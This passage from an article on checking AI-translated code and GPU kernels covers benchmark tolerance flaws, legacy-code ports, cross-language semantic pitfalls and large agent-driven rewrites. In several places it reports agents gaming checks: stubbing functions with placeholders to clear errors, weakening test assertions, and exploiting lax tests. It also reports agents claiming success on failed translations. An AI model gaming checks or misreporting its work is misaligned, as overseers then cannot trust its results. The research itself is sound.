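Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because a run with half a million neurons passed after 50 steps and one with 1,280 neurons failed after a single step. The program compares only the spike values at the final step, so it catches the error only if a spike value is wrong at that step. According to Ludwig and colleagues, whether that happens depends on the neurons' random starting states, which vary with the size of the arrays.

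In a run of one step, the missing subtraction matters only for a neuron whose waiting time is about to end. Any other neuron behaves the same in both programs, because it either has no time left and can respond or has a long time left and cannot. The input with 1,280 neurons happened to start with at least one neuron whose wait was about to end. The run of 200 steps exposed the error because the neurons had time to fire, wait and drift away from the source program's behaviour.

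The values at neuron 0 were 0.000 and 0.001, a mismatch only just outside the program's tolerance of 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.002, this neuron would have passed. Comparing the stored waiting times as well as the spikes would have exposed the error after a single step in almost any run.

### A value check that accepts zeros

Kaizen's value checks found errors that compilation had missed. In some benchmarks for GPU kernels, however, the value check itself can't tell right from wrong. The best-known is KernelBench, which has 250 tasks. In each, a language model has to write a kernel that does the same as a given PyTorch program, only faster. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* page explains that the test runs the kernel on random inputs and compares its outputs with PyTorch's. An output *x* passes against PyTorch's value *y* if

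$$|x-y|\le a+r\,|y|.$$

For 16-bit formats, both the absolute tolerance *a* and the relative tolerance *r* are 0.01.

*Softmax*, a common last step in classifiers, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With 10,000 classes, the average share is 0.0001. Suppose a kernel ignores its input and returns only zeros. For an average entry, the test computes

$$|0-0.0001|=0.0001\le 0.01+0.01\times 0.0001=0.010001,$$

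so the zero passes with about a hundredfold margin. Even the largest share is usually only about 0.003 if the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, so the other zeros pass too. Yet every entry is off by 100 percent, and the shares add up to 0 instead of 1.

KernelBench's own softmax task is more extreme. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) points out that each row has 393,216 entries, which average 0.0000025. It also reports that an all-zero output passes the 16-bit test on 4 of the first 60 tasks, and that 2 of those 4 pass even with the tighter float32 tolerance of 0.0001.

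In Agarwal and colleagues' own experiments, two wrong softmax kernels passed the correctness check. One divided each row into pieces of 1,024 entries and applied softmax to each piece separately. Its rows added up to 384 instead of 1, so its values were typically 384 times too large. It passed because those values were only about 0.001, far below the tolerance, and for two days the team thought it was their best result. The other kernel wrote only 0.3 percent of its output and seemed to run 283 times as fast as PyTorch. The team investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible.

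Either kernel would have failed a test that checks whether each row adds up to 1, or one that measures error relative to the size of the whole output. Different inputs can also help. *KernelBenchX* (2026) adds a second test in which about one input value in a thousand is 50 times larger than usual. In a softmax over 10,000 classes, one of these large values would almost always account for most of the total, so an output of zeros would fail.

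### Outputs that hardly depend on the input

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already looked for KernelBench tasks with uninformative outputs. They flagged a task if its outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, varied too little, or changed by less than 0.01 when the random inputs changed. Nine of the 100 simplest tasks had at least one of these problems.

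In a more complicated task, the PyTorch program performs a convolution, averages the result over all channels and then applies softmax to the one remaining channel. Softmax of a single value is always 1, so the rest of the program always returns the same constant. One accepted kernel wrote this constant directly and ran about 124 times as fast as PyTorch. The constant is the right answer here, but a kernel with any error in the convolution would return it too, so the test can't detect such errors.

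When Lange and colleagues removed all the tasks they considered flawed, their system's average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times. Wrong values don't explain the whole drop, because they also removed tasks in which the PyTorch program was needlessly slow. Estimates of how many tasks are unsuitable also depend on the criteria used. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* update, the evaluation organisation METR removed 43. *KernelFoundry* (2026) calls one of the numerical criteria too strict, and the other three would remove only 27 of the 250. Language models also sometimes deliberately exploit weak tests to raise their scores.

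### Why a smaller tolerance is not enough

Using a smaller tolerance to fix the softmax problem can also reject correct kernels, because rounding makes their results differ from PyTorch's. *MKEvolve* (2026) reports tests of an attention block, a standard part of a language model, in a 16-bit format. An absolute tolerance of 0.001 rejected every correct output, while 0.01 missed two of five planted bugs. For another block, 0.01 rejected every correct output and 0.1 missed two of six bugs. The paper proposes comparing the result of each operation inside the block, with a tolerance based on the errors of correct runs.

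Testing at only one size can also miss errors. GPU kernels often process a row in blocks whose length is a power of two, so a row of three numbers leaves one unused place in a block of four. For softmax, the kernel should fill this place with minus infinity, because *e*<sup>−∞</sup> is 0 and adds nothing to the total. If it uses 0 instead, it adds *e*<sup>0</sup> = 1. For the row 0, 0, 0, the correct outputs are 1/3 each, but the faulty kernel returns 1/4. A row of 256 numbers fills its block, so a test using only that size would not detect the error.

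*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) planted this bug and eight others in working kernels. A test with one shape, one number format and a loose tolerance accepted all nine. A test with varied shapes and tighter tolerances caught all nine and accepted all 15 correct kernels. The softmax bug showed up in none of ten tests with regular sizes and in six of ten with awkward sizes.

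The nine-out-of-nine result probably overstates KernelBench's weakness. One of the bugs leaves out a factor of one half in GELU, which doubles every output. At *x* = 1 the kernel returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, an error that a tolerance of 0.01 would catch at any size. Sarkar also wrote the bugs himself, based on documented mistakes by language models, so their number doesn't show how often models make them.

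Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined 2,638 generated kernels from a public training collection, all of which had passed the collection's own tests. They ran each kernel with other shapes and number formats, repeated the runs to see whether the results changed, and put NaNs and infinities into the inputs. They found that 62.1 percent of the kernels failed at least one of these checks, and 39.5 percent failed in a way that would count as a failure at any tolerance.

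Most of the 39.5 percent had replaced a NaN or an infinity with an ordinary number. For example, a kernel may set negative values to zero with a maximum instruction that returns 0 when given NaN and 0, where PyTorch would return NaN. A check for finite output would pass this kernel and fail a correct one. Whether the difference matters depends on the kernel's contract, since many users never intend to process NaNs. Without the check for replaced NaNs and infinities, the share of failures that don't depend on a tolerance drops to 8.7 percent, but 42.9 percent of the kernels still fail at least one check.

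Earlier, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that KernelBench overstates correctness by 31 percent, partly because it doesn't vary shapes or the layout of data in memory. Results are much better when a system applies stricter tests while it searches for faster kernels. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that reruns its kernels on unfamiliar shapes and extreme values. Of the new best kernels it had checked this way by November 2026, 95.9 percent passed and 1.8 percent failed. These kernels had already passed the benchmark's official test on every workload, which is stricter than testing on one fixed shape.

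### From Fortran to C++

Many climate, physics and chemistry programs are written in Fortran, which fewer and fewer programmers know. In *LLM-Assisted Translation of Legacy FORTRAN Codes to C++*, Ranasinghe, Jones and colleagues (2025) had several open-weight models translate 344 small programs, up to 128 times each. They measured separately how often the C++ code compiled and how closely its output resembled the Fortran program's. Larger models did better on both measures, but all of them made errors.

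The output measure gives partial credit for similar text, so a high score doesn't mean the numbers agree. It also rounds every number to four decimal places, which turns both 0.00004 and 0.00001 into 0. Small values can be badly wrong without lowering the score, as in the softmax test.

After earlier work on small programs, researchers began using agents that test and repair their translations. *From Legacy Fortran to Portable Kokkos* (2025) describes such a workflow for translating individual Fortran kernels to Kokkos, a C++ library that lets the same code run on GPUs from different makers. In 2026, researchers used agents and language models to port complete scientific models.

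Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues (2026), in *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model*, directed Claude Code as it translated about 74,000 lines of the ocean model FESOM2, first to C and then to C++ with Kokkos. An earlier attempt failed because the assistant kept making small "improvements" that produced plausible output, such as replacing a lookup table with an approximate formula. This time they allowed only a literal, line-by-line translation, so that any difference in behaviour had to be a bug.

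The most expensive bug was a single constant, which the C code set to 0.000000001 instead of 0.1. It belongs to a method that steps the ocean forward in time by combining the current rate of change, *f*<sub>now</sub>, with the previous one:

$$\left(\tfrac32+\varepsilon\right)f_{\text{now}}-\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)f_{\text{previous}}.$$

If both rates are 10, the result is 10 whatever ε is. If they are 10 and 9, the result is 10.6 with the right constant and 10.5 with the wrong one. Short time steps make successive rates nearly equal, so quick tests showed almost no difference. At the longer step used for real simulations, the Arctic Ocean became unstable after about 110 simulated days, which is more than 5,000 steps at the half-hour step of the model's coarsest grid. The assistant had relied on a comment in the code that stated the wrong value.

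The finished C version stayed close to the Fortran original over five simulated years. Sea-surface temperatures, averaged over that time, typically differed by 0.006 °C. Sea-ice velocity agreed less well, with a correlation of about 0.92. The Kokkos version matched the C version bit for bit on ordinary processors for a simulated year. This was possible because both versions could use the same compiler and order of arithmetic.

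How closely the translated code's results must match the original's depends on the program. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (2026) describes how agents rewrote part of the quantum-chemistry program GAMESS from an old version of Fortran to a newer one. It requires exact numerical reproduction, down to a twelve-digit energy, because "a plausible-looking wrong answer can pass a test suite". In *ORB5X* (2026), the developers of a plasma simulation checked translated routines against the original code, unit tests, and benchmark data from the full program.

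Tests of separate routines can miss errors in the code that connects them. Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro (2026), in *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent*, ported the atmosphere model NICAM from Fortran to C++ with Claude Code. They recorded each Fortran routine's inputs and outputs and usually required the C++ outputs to match to about 13 digits. All the physics routines passed, but when the whole model was run, the heat radiation reaching the surface was consistently wrong. The C++ model lacked a step that calculates the initial surface temperature. The routine tests had taken this temperature from the recorded Fortran data, so they could not detect that the step was missing.

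Whole-model runs are harder to compare because the atmosphere is chaotic, and tiny rounding differences soon lead to different weather. Ren and colleagues therefore ran each version 100 times, with changes of at most 0.0000000001 °C to the starting temperatures. For each of 59 quantities, such as average energy, they calculated

$$z=\frac{\text{result of one run}-\text{mean of the Fortran runs}}{\text{standard deviation of the Fortran runs}}.$$

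In both versions, 95.3 percent of the scores lay between −2 and 2, so the C++ runs differed from the Fortran runs about as much as the Fortran runs differed from one another. Each run covered only ten simulated days, so this comparison could miss an error like the ocean model's wrong constant, whose effect took 110 days to appear.

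## Moving general-purpose programs between languages

The translated climate models in the previous section may produce numbers that differ from the original's in the last digits. Most other software, such as web services and payroll systems, works with text, records and whole numbers, and a correct translation usually has to return exactly what the source returns. Results are then simpler to compare because nobody has to choose a tolerance. Translation is still hard because the same basic operation can behave differently in different languages.

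### Operations that differ between languages

Dividing −7 by 3 gives about −2.33. Python's whole-number division rounds this down to −3, and Rust's rounds it towards zero, to −2. The remainders differ too, because the quotient and the remainder must together give back −7:

$$-7=3\times(-3)+2=3\times(-2)+(-1).$$

Suppose a program finds the hour five hours before 2 a.m. by computing `(2 - 5) % 24`. Python returns 21, or 9 p.m., and Rust returns −3. Both results are whole numbers, and the two versions agree in every test that doesn't cross midnight.

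Rust also has the functions `div_euclid` and `rem_euclid`, whose remainder is never negative. They fix the clock, but they match Python only if the divisor is positive:

| Operation | −7 by 3 | 7 by −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −3, remainder 2 | −3, remainder −2 |
| Rust, ordinary division | −2, remainder −1 | −2, remainder 1 |
| Rust, `div_euclid` and `rem_euclid` | −3, remainder 2 | −2, remainder 1 |

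Whole numbers also have different limits. In Python they can grow until memory runs out, while Rust's default integer type, `i32`, has a maximum of 2,147,483,647. If a shop sells three million items at 1,000 cents each, Python gives a total of 3,000,000,000 cents. With `i32`, a debug build, which developers typically use for testing, stops with an error. A release build, which users typically get, wraps around by default and returns −1,294,967,296. A test with a few thousand items passes in both builds.

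COBOL, a language from around 1960 that many banks still use for accounts, calculates in decimal. A field declared as `PIC 9(5)V99` has five digits before the decimal point and two after. Most newer languages use binary floating-point numbers by default, which can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. In Python, 1.15 × 100 is 114.99999999999999, so a program that converts 1.15 dollars to cents by dropping the fraction gets 114 instead of the 115 it would get in COBOL.

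A decimal library solves this problem, but the translator must also reproduce the rounding rule. When a result has too many decimals for its field, COBOL drops the extra digits unless the statement includes the word `ROUNDED`. A tax of 7.5 percent on 19.99 dollars is 1.49925 dollars, which COBOL stores as 1.49. A candidate translation that rounds to the nearest cent stores 1.50. Each record still looks right, but over a million such sales the totals differ by 10,000 dollars.

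Smith (2026) reports in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* that OpenAI's newest models have improved substantially on coding tests in COBOL and Fortran. Smith adds that translating the code is only half the challenge, because a migration must also preserve business logic, arithmetic precision and production behaviour. A benchmark can measure whether arithmetic precision is preserved only if its test data includes amounts like 19.99, where the rounding rule changes the result.

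Even the length of a text depends on the language. Python counts characters, JavaScript counts 16-bit units, and Rust's `len` counts bytes:

| Text | Python | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| cafe | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| café | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| one thumbs-up emoji | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If a sign-up form allows names of up to eight characters, the Python source accepts "François", but a Rust translation that uses `len` rejects it. Tests with unaccented English names would not expose the error.

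*Escaping* means writing special characters in a form that another program can read safely. Python's standard library writes "café" in JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, as `"caf\u00e9"` by default. Serde JSON, the usual library for this in Rust, writes `"café"`. Any JSON reader decodes both to the same word, so most users wouldn't notice the difference. But a program that checks a digital signature over the raw bytes would reject the Rust version. The contract has to state whether the bytes must match or only the decoded text.

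Databases differ in how they treat missing text. NULL marks a missing value, and Oracle's database treats an empty string as NULL, while PostgreSQL treats it as ordinary text of length zero. Suppose a program adds three customers, one with an email address, one with an empty string in that field and one with NULL:

| Operation | Oracle | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Count the customers whose email is NULL | 2 | 1 |
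| Count the customers whose email equals an empty string | 0 | 1 |
| Join the text "Ada" to a NULL | Ada | NULL |

Comparing these counts immediately after moving the data would not reveal the difference. Oracle has already stored the old empty strings as NULL, so PostgreSQL receives them as NULL and returns the same counts. The counts differ only after someone adds a new customer with an empty string.

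### What Rust's compiler guarantees

Many current projects translate programs into Rust because it prevents most memory errors. In C, a program that reads the eleventh element of a ten-element array may get whatever the neighbouring memory contains, and a program that writes there may overwrite it. A C program can also keep using memory after releasing it, when that memory may already hold something else. Attackers use such errors to read secrets or take control of a program. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, attribute up to 70 percent of severe security vulnerabilities to memory errors.

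In Rust, every value has one owner, and the program releases the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. The compiler rejects code in which a reference could outlive its value, or in which two threads could change the same value without coordinating. It can't determine every array index in advance, so the program checks indices while it runs. If an index is out of range, the program *panics*, which normally means it stops with an error.

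As Arvinte and Cornelius point out, this guarantee holds only if the program and everything it depends on avoid `unsafe`, a keyword that lets programmers do things the compiler can't check. Nearly every Rust program depends on some unsafe code, because the standard library contains it. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports memory bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries, some of which safe code can trigger. The compiler can be wrong too. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, describes a program of only five lines that uses no `unsafe` code and still reads memory the program has already released. Despite these bugs, safe Rust rules out most of the memory errors that are possible in C.

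The more important limit for translation is that the Rust compiler never reads the source program. If the source gives a discount when `age >= 65` and the candidate translation requires `age > 65`, the candidate compiles and is memory-safe, but 65-year-olds pay full price. Rust's checks are much stricter than C's, but they still test the program's form, not whether its values match the source's.

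Preserving a program's behaviour can conflict with making its memory use safe. According to *C2SAFERRUST* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025), the rule-based converter C2Rust turns C into functionally identical Rust, but its output makes heavy use of `unsafe`. Language models write more natural Rust but can make mistakes. Nitin and colleagues therefore run C2Rust first, then have a language model rewrite the output into safer code one piece at a time, and run the program's tests after each piece. If a test fails, the most recent piece is the likely cause.

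### A safe program with a broken security check

*SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) found that some classes of vulnerability in C programs persist after translation to Rust. For example, if a C program lets users insert their own commands into a database query, a faithful Rust version has the same vulnerability.

A translation can also create a vulnerability that the source didn't have. Suppose a Python program approves a purchase if at least 10 credits would remain afterwards. A customer with 30 credits tries to spend 50. Python calculates 30 − 50 = −20 and refuses. If the Rust candidate stores credits in `u32`, a 32-bit type without negative numbers, a release build wraps around by default:

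$$30-50\ \rightarrow\ 2^{32}-20=4{,}294{,}967{,}276.$$

This is more than 10, so the candidate approves the purchase. The candidate has no memory error and would pass a test in which every customer has enough credits.

Python's `assert` statement is also easy to mistranslate. In an ordinary run, `assert user.is_admin` stops anyone who is not an administrator. Rust's `debug_assert!` looks like a natural translation, but the compiler leaves it out of release builds by default, so those builds let anyone through. Rust's `assert!` would keep the check. The Python source was already fragile, because Python also drops assertions when run in optimised mode.

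A validation rule can behave differently in a new database even when its code is unchanged. If the column `approved_by` must not be NULL, Oracle rejects a payment whose approver is an empty string, because it treats empty strings as NULL. PostgreSQL accepts the payment, so the candidate translation needs an additional rule that rejects empty strings.

Anyone who rewrites a program for security also has to decide which behaviour to drop. If an input makes the C source write past the end of an array, the C standard doesn't define what should happen, so there is no correct result to copy. The contract needs to specify an outcome for such inputs, such as the candidate reporting an error.

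Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company's security team used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust. The team used *differential fuzzing*, which runs both versions on large numbers of generated inputs and looks for differences. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new library was as fast as the old one and that the AI's translations still needed human oversight.

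An image decoder is well suited to this method. It takes one file and returns pixels, which should match exactly between the two versions, and a computer can generate millions of damaged files for testing. Damaged files matter because attackers use them. Suppose a file's header specifies 100 pixels but the file contains only 90. The C library returns an error, while the candidate fills the gap with black pixels. The candidate is memory-safe and returns an image of the right size, but it has accepted a file that the C library rejects.

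### Benchmarks of whole C projects

To measure how often translations keep a program's behaviour, researchers have collected C projects and run tests on the Rust versions. One collection, CRUST-Bench, contains 100 C repositories with handwritten safe Rust interfaces and tests. Larson (2025) reports in *Translating C to Rust* that OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, solved 15 percent of the tasks on its first attempt and 37 percent when it could repair its code. Compilation was a major obstacle because the models often got types and reference lifetimes wrong.

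Repair also helped on Farrukh and colleagues' 2,653 C programs. The best of the six models they tested, GPT-4o, translated 54 percent successfully without repeated repair and 80 percent with it. Current models are much stronger than o1 or GPT-4o, so these rates mainly show how much repair helped earlier models.

*Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) describes Rustine, an automated system that translated 23 C programs of up to 13,200 lines into Rust. All 23 translations compiled, so compilation is no evidence here that a translation matches its source. The projects' tests check behaviour through *assertions*, which are single statements about what must be true, such as "the result is 5". Of 1,221,192 assertions, 1,063,099 held, or 87 percent.

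The 87 percent is the share of all assertions that passed, not the share of programs that were translated correctly. A project with 200,000 assertions counts a thousand times as much as one with 200, so one large project can dominate the result. The tests also ran only 72 percent of the lines on average, and an error in the remaining lines would not lower the score. Still, the translations were a useful start. Where they failed some tests, developers needed 4.5 hours on average to complete the translation, with Rustine's help in debugging.

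### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside a browser. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, as in C. In May 2026 its founder, Jarred Sumner, directed Claude agents that translated all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Up to 64 agents worked at once, and the work cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so the account comes from a company with an interest in the outcome.

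Sumner asked for a literal translation, as Koldunov and colleagues did with their ocean model. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for differences from the Zig version. The agents also had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors. At one point they cleared some of them by replacing the functions with placeholders, until Sumner changed their instructions.

The most valuable resource was Bun's test suite. It was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux it had 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 assertions. The Rust version passed the entire suite on Linux, macOS and Windows before Sumner merged it into the main code, and he reports that no tests were skipped or deleted.

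By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but no longer did in the Rust version. His team had fixed them all. He attributes most of them to code that looks the same in both languages but means different things.

One came from `debug_assert!`. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so a program works out its argument in every build. A line in Bun added a file to a list and, within the same assertion, checked the position it received. The Rust version had this form:

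`debug_assert!(add(file) == expected);`

In release builds, the compiler removed the whole expression, including the call that added the file. React developers then found that their pages sometimes failed to update after a change. The debug build worked, so testing it could not reveal the error.

Another regression came from a placeholder. Bun keeps long file names in a main list and, when that is full, in additional blocks. In the Zig version each block had room for 2,048 names. An agent had written 64 as a temporary value, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right one, and the 64 remained. Sumner's figures for the two limits fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 usable blocks:

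$$8192+4095\times2048=8{,}394{,}752,\qquad 8192+4095\times64=270{,}272.$$

A test with a few thousand files would never reach either limit, but some real projects exceeded the lower one. They then also hit an indexing error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Rust's checks helped here by making the program panic, whereas the Zig version on Linux and macOS, built without such checks, would have written past the end of the array.

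A panic is still a failure. Bun can read text in UTF-16, a format that uses at least two bytes per character. If a text had an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the last one and returned the rest. The Rust version used a library function that panics on an odd length, which stopped the whole process. On a server that reads text from strangers, one extra byte could interrupt the service.

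The fourth regression that Sumner describes added a letter to a package name. Bun marks colours in its messages with codes such as `<r>`. The Zig version replaced these codes before inserting names into the message, but the Rust version replaced them afterwards. One command prints package names as links, and each link ends with a backslash. The Rust version treated the backslash and the following `<` as an escaped character and printed the code's `r` as text, so the package *oxfmt* appeared as *oxfmtr*.

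Nineteen regressions in half a million lines is one for every 28,000 lines, which seems very good for an 11-day translation. But the count includes only errors that somebody noticed, and Sumner made it before the first stable release of the Rust version on 20 August. The later announcements don't give a comparable number. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists another 166 in October. These totals can include old bugs from the Zig version, so they don't measure the quality of the translation.

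Users can't always tell an error from a deliberate change either. エンジニアノート's *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese engineer's log of upgrading two programs, lists four things that broke. One was a function that reads from a paused data stream. It used to return everything that had arrived, but in version 1.4 it returns only one piece, so a program that calls it once continues with incomplete data of the right type. The release notes for version 1.4 list breaking changes, so the differences in the log may be intentional, but the program loses part of its data either way.

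The translation also reduced memory use. In the last Zig version, building the same project 2,000 times in one process used 6,745 MB of memory, because each build failed to release about 3 MB. The Rust version used 609 MB. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed the change.

Other teams now attempt projects of this size. Anthropic reports that individual developers at the company moved ten code packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, to new languages within a month. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how GitHub moved the software that runs its coding agent to 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". But line counts don't measure how closely the new program's behaviour matches the old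 one's.

Stenberg, who maintains curl, a C program that transfers data over the internet, is less impressed by the speed. His *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026) discusses two recent AI-written versions of curl, one of which reportedly cost $8,600. He points out that the AI had excellent documentation and thousands of test cases, and only had to convert the C code and "polish until the tests work". In his view, writing the code once was never the hard part, because curl's behaviour comes from years of decisions and user feedback. The tests may not capture all of that experience.

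### Anthropic's Messages API

Customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps send requests to Claude through an interface called the Messages API. Each request contains a conversation and some settings, and the response contains the model's reply in a fixed format. Between early 2024 and autumn 2026, traffic grew about 1,800-fold, and Anthropic moved the API from Python to Rust to use less computing power per request. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version of the central code in about a week, but that showing it behaved like the Python version took much longer.

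Anthropic attributes the difficulty to the API already being in use. Customers come to rely on quirks that no test covers, and it is hard to write a definition of "correct" that includes them all. For instance, an API may always have accepted numbers written as text, such as "5" instead of 5. If no test covers this, a strict new version can pass every test and still reject requests that used to work.

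In April 2026 the Rust version passed about 98 percent of its tests. But when the team compared the two versions on inputs from production traffic, only about a quarter of the results matched.

The two percentages are compatible because they have different denominators. The first is a share of the tests, each of which counts once, however common the behaviour it covers. The second is a share of the production inputs that the team compared. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tests fail. If one of those 20 covers a field that appears in three quarters of all responses, that error alone is enough to lower the match rate to 25 percent. Correcting it would raise the test score only from 98.0 to 98.1 percent but could raise the match rate to nearly 100 percent.

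Small errors also add up, because a real request depends on many behaviours at once and a typical test checks only a few. If a response depended on 69 independent details, and the Rust version got each of them right 98 percent of the time, the whole response would match with a probability of

$$0.98^{69}\approx0.25.$$

Real errors aren't independent, so this calculation only illustrates the size of the effect. It also doesn't follow that three quarters of customers would have received a wrong answer. A strict comparison counts a harmless difference, such as another way of escaping "é", the same as a wrong price. And the quarter is a share of the inputs the team compared, which may not be typical of all traffic.

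The 98 percent was also less reliable than it looked. An audit found more than 100 weakened assertions in the tests, which accepted results that the earlier versions would have rejected. For example, "the error code is 400" could become "there is an error code", and a candidate that returns 500 would then pass without any change to the program. Comparing production results avoids this problem because the expected answer comes from the running Python version, which isn't affected by an agent's edits to the tests.

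The team replayed one model reply to both versions and compared the results. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so if each version had called Claude separately, the replies would have differed even if both versions worked perfectly. With the same reply, any difference in the results had to come from the API's own code, such as how it divides the reply into parts or counts its tokens.

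Replaying recorded replies can hide errors in how a candidate version of the API turns the customer's request into input for the model. If the candidate dropped the customer's last message, the model would normally give a different answer, but with a recorded reply the final responses could still match. The tester therefore also has to compare what each version sends to the model.

Teams of Claude agents found and corrected the differences. Anthropic announced the completed migration on 25 November, about seven months after the April figures. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that the new version uses about 70 percent less processor time per request, and that both people and agents reviewed the code before it went into use. Comparisons on live traffic cover only the requests that customers send while the comparison is running, so a feature that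 most customers use once a year would still need its own test.

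## Why coding agents accept their own well-formed errors

Anthropic compared its two API versions on production traffic, but a coding agent working alone usually relies on *self-validation*, the checks that it writes and runs on its own work. It reads the source, writes a candidate translation and a check, and then runs the check. If the check fails, the agent repairs the translation and tries again. When the check passes, it reports that the work is done.

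After the first step of this loop, nothing depends on what the source computes unless the check also runs the source or uses results recorded from it. Suppose an agent replaces PyTorch's standard deviation function with the JAX function of the same name. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, JAX returns 1.118, which passes the agent's check that the result is a single finite number. A more careful agent might calculate the expected value with NumPy, but NumPy divides by *n*, as JAX does, and also returns 1.118. The translation passes this comparison of values but is still wrong, because the PyTorch source returns 1.291.

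The agents that Song and colleagues tested often checked only form, such as whether a summary of the gradients could be saved as JSON or whether a synthetic batch gave finite outputs. A synthetic batch is data that the agent makes up, so there are no source results to compare against unless the agent also runs the source code on it.

### Reported and measured success

In the first version of the benchmark, all eight systems judged more than 90 percent of their attempts successful. The evaluator passed 0 to 29 percent, depending on the system, so the gaps ranged from 66.6 to 97.8 percentage points. The largest gap must be Qwen3 Coder's, because it declared success on 44 of 45 tasks and passed none. Across all the systems, seven attempts delivered no converted program, and Song and colleagues report that such attempts typically still claimed success.

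A report of success is useful only if agents give it less often when they are wrong than when they are right. Claude Opus 4.7, the best system, passed 13 of 45 tasks but judged more than 90 percent successful. It therefore reported at least 41 successes, and at least 28 of those were among its 32 wrong candidates. The likelihood ratio is at most 32/28, or 1.14, the same as for Claude Code's form check. A report of success raises the chance of a match from 28.9 percent to at most 31.7 percent.

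The gap between declared and actual success also depends on how hard the tasks are. An agent that always declares success overstates its pass rate by its failure rate. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten newer models on requested changes to Python projects. The models completed about 95 percent of the requests when given them one at a time, so declaring success every time would overstate that result by only about 5 points. The gaps in the translation benchmark are large partly because its tasks were hard for the systems of the time.

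Weak tests are probably not the only cause of overconfidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which three agents estimated their chance of success on coding tasks. They succeeded on 22 to 35 percent of the tasks, and all three systematically overestimated their chances. They gave estimates before the work as well as after it, and an agent that hasn't started has no test results to mislead it.

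### One loss in two fields

The example from the first section, in which a candidate returned 0.245 instead of 12.49, shows how an agent's test can compare numbers and still miss an error. It comes from a DPO conversion of the language model BLOOM. The source returns the ordinary loss, called the *forward loss*, and the DPO loss in separate fields:

| Field | Source | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Forward loss | 12.49 | 0.245 |
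| DPO loss | 0.245 | 0.245 |

The agent's test checked that the returned loss equaled the loss the DPO trainer reports. Both were 0.245, so the test passed. The evaluator instead compared each field with the same field in the source, and the forward losses differed by 12.245.

Checking whether the numbers looked plausible would not have helped. A forward loss of 12.49 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 266,000 for the correct token, while the candidate's loss of 0.245 corresponds to 78 percent, which is more believable.

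Song and colleagues found that more than one agent made the same mix-up in DPO conversions of Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-4. When several agents make the same mistake, the instructions may have contributed to it.

### Were the instructions unclear?

The agents' prompts described the interface of the finished program. The acceptance criteria mostly concerned form, such as whether the program loaded cleanly and produced summaries that could be saved as text. The DPO prompt also included an instruction to compute the DPO loss explicitly. An agent could reasonably have concluded that it should return this loss, and that a well-formed program counted as a success.

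If "success" meant only the right form, some of the agents' reports would be nearly accurate. Claude Code passed the form stage on 91 percent of the tasks and reported success on more than 90 percent. Other systems would still have overstated their results. Qwen3 Coder reported 44 successes but produced 24 well-formed candidates, and GLM 5 reported at least 41 but produced 22. In 73 of the 355 attempts, the evaluator could not construct the candidate with the real settings, so these attempts arguably failed a criterion that was stated in the prompts.

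The prompts also gave numerical agreement with the source as a goal. The agents were writing wrappers around the original PyTorch model, so they had both PyTorch and the source program, and running the source on one batch would have shown which loss belonged in which field. Confusion between two losses also can't explain the failures in supervised fine-tuning, which has only one loss. DPO conversions had the most full passes of the three methods, despite the ambiguous instruction.

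An unclear contract therefore probably explains part of the gap, mainly for the systems that were good at producing the right form. It is hard to say how much it explains, because the paper doesn't describe how the researchers collected the agents' verdicts. An agent could honestly answer yes to "Did you follow the instructions?" and no to "Does the program match the source?" Repeating the experiment with prompts that define both losses, and asking the second question, would help separate confusion from overconfidence.

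### What more tokens bought

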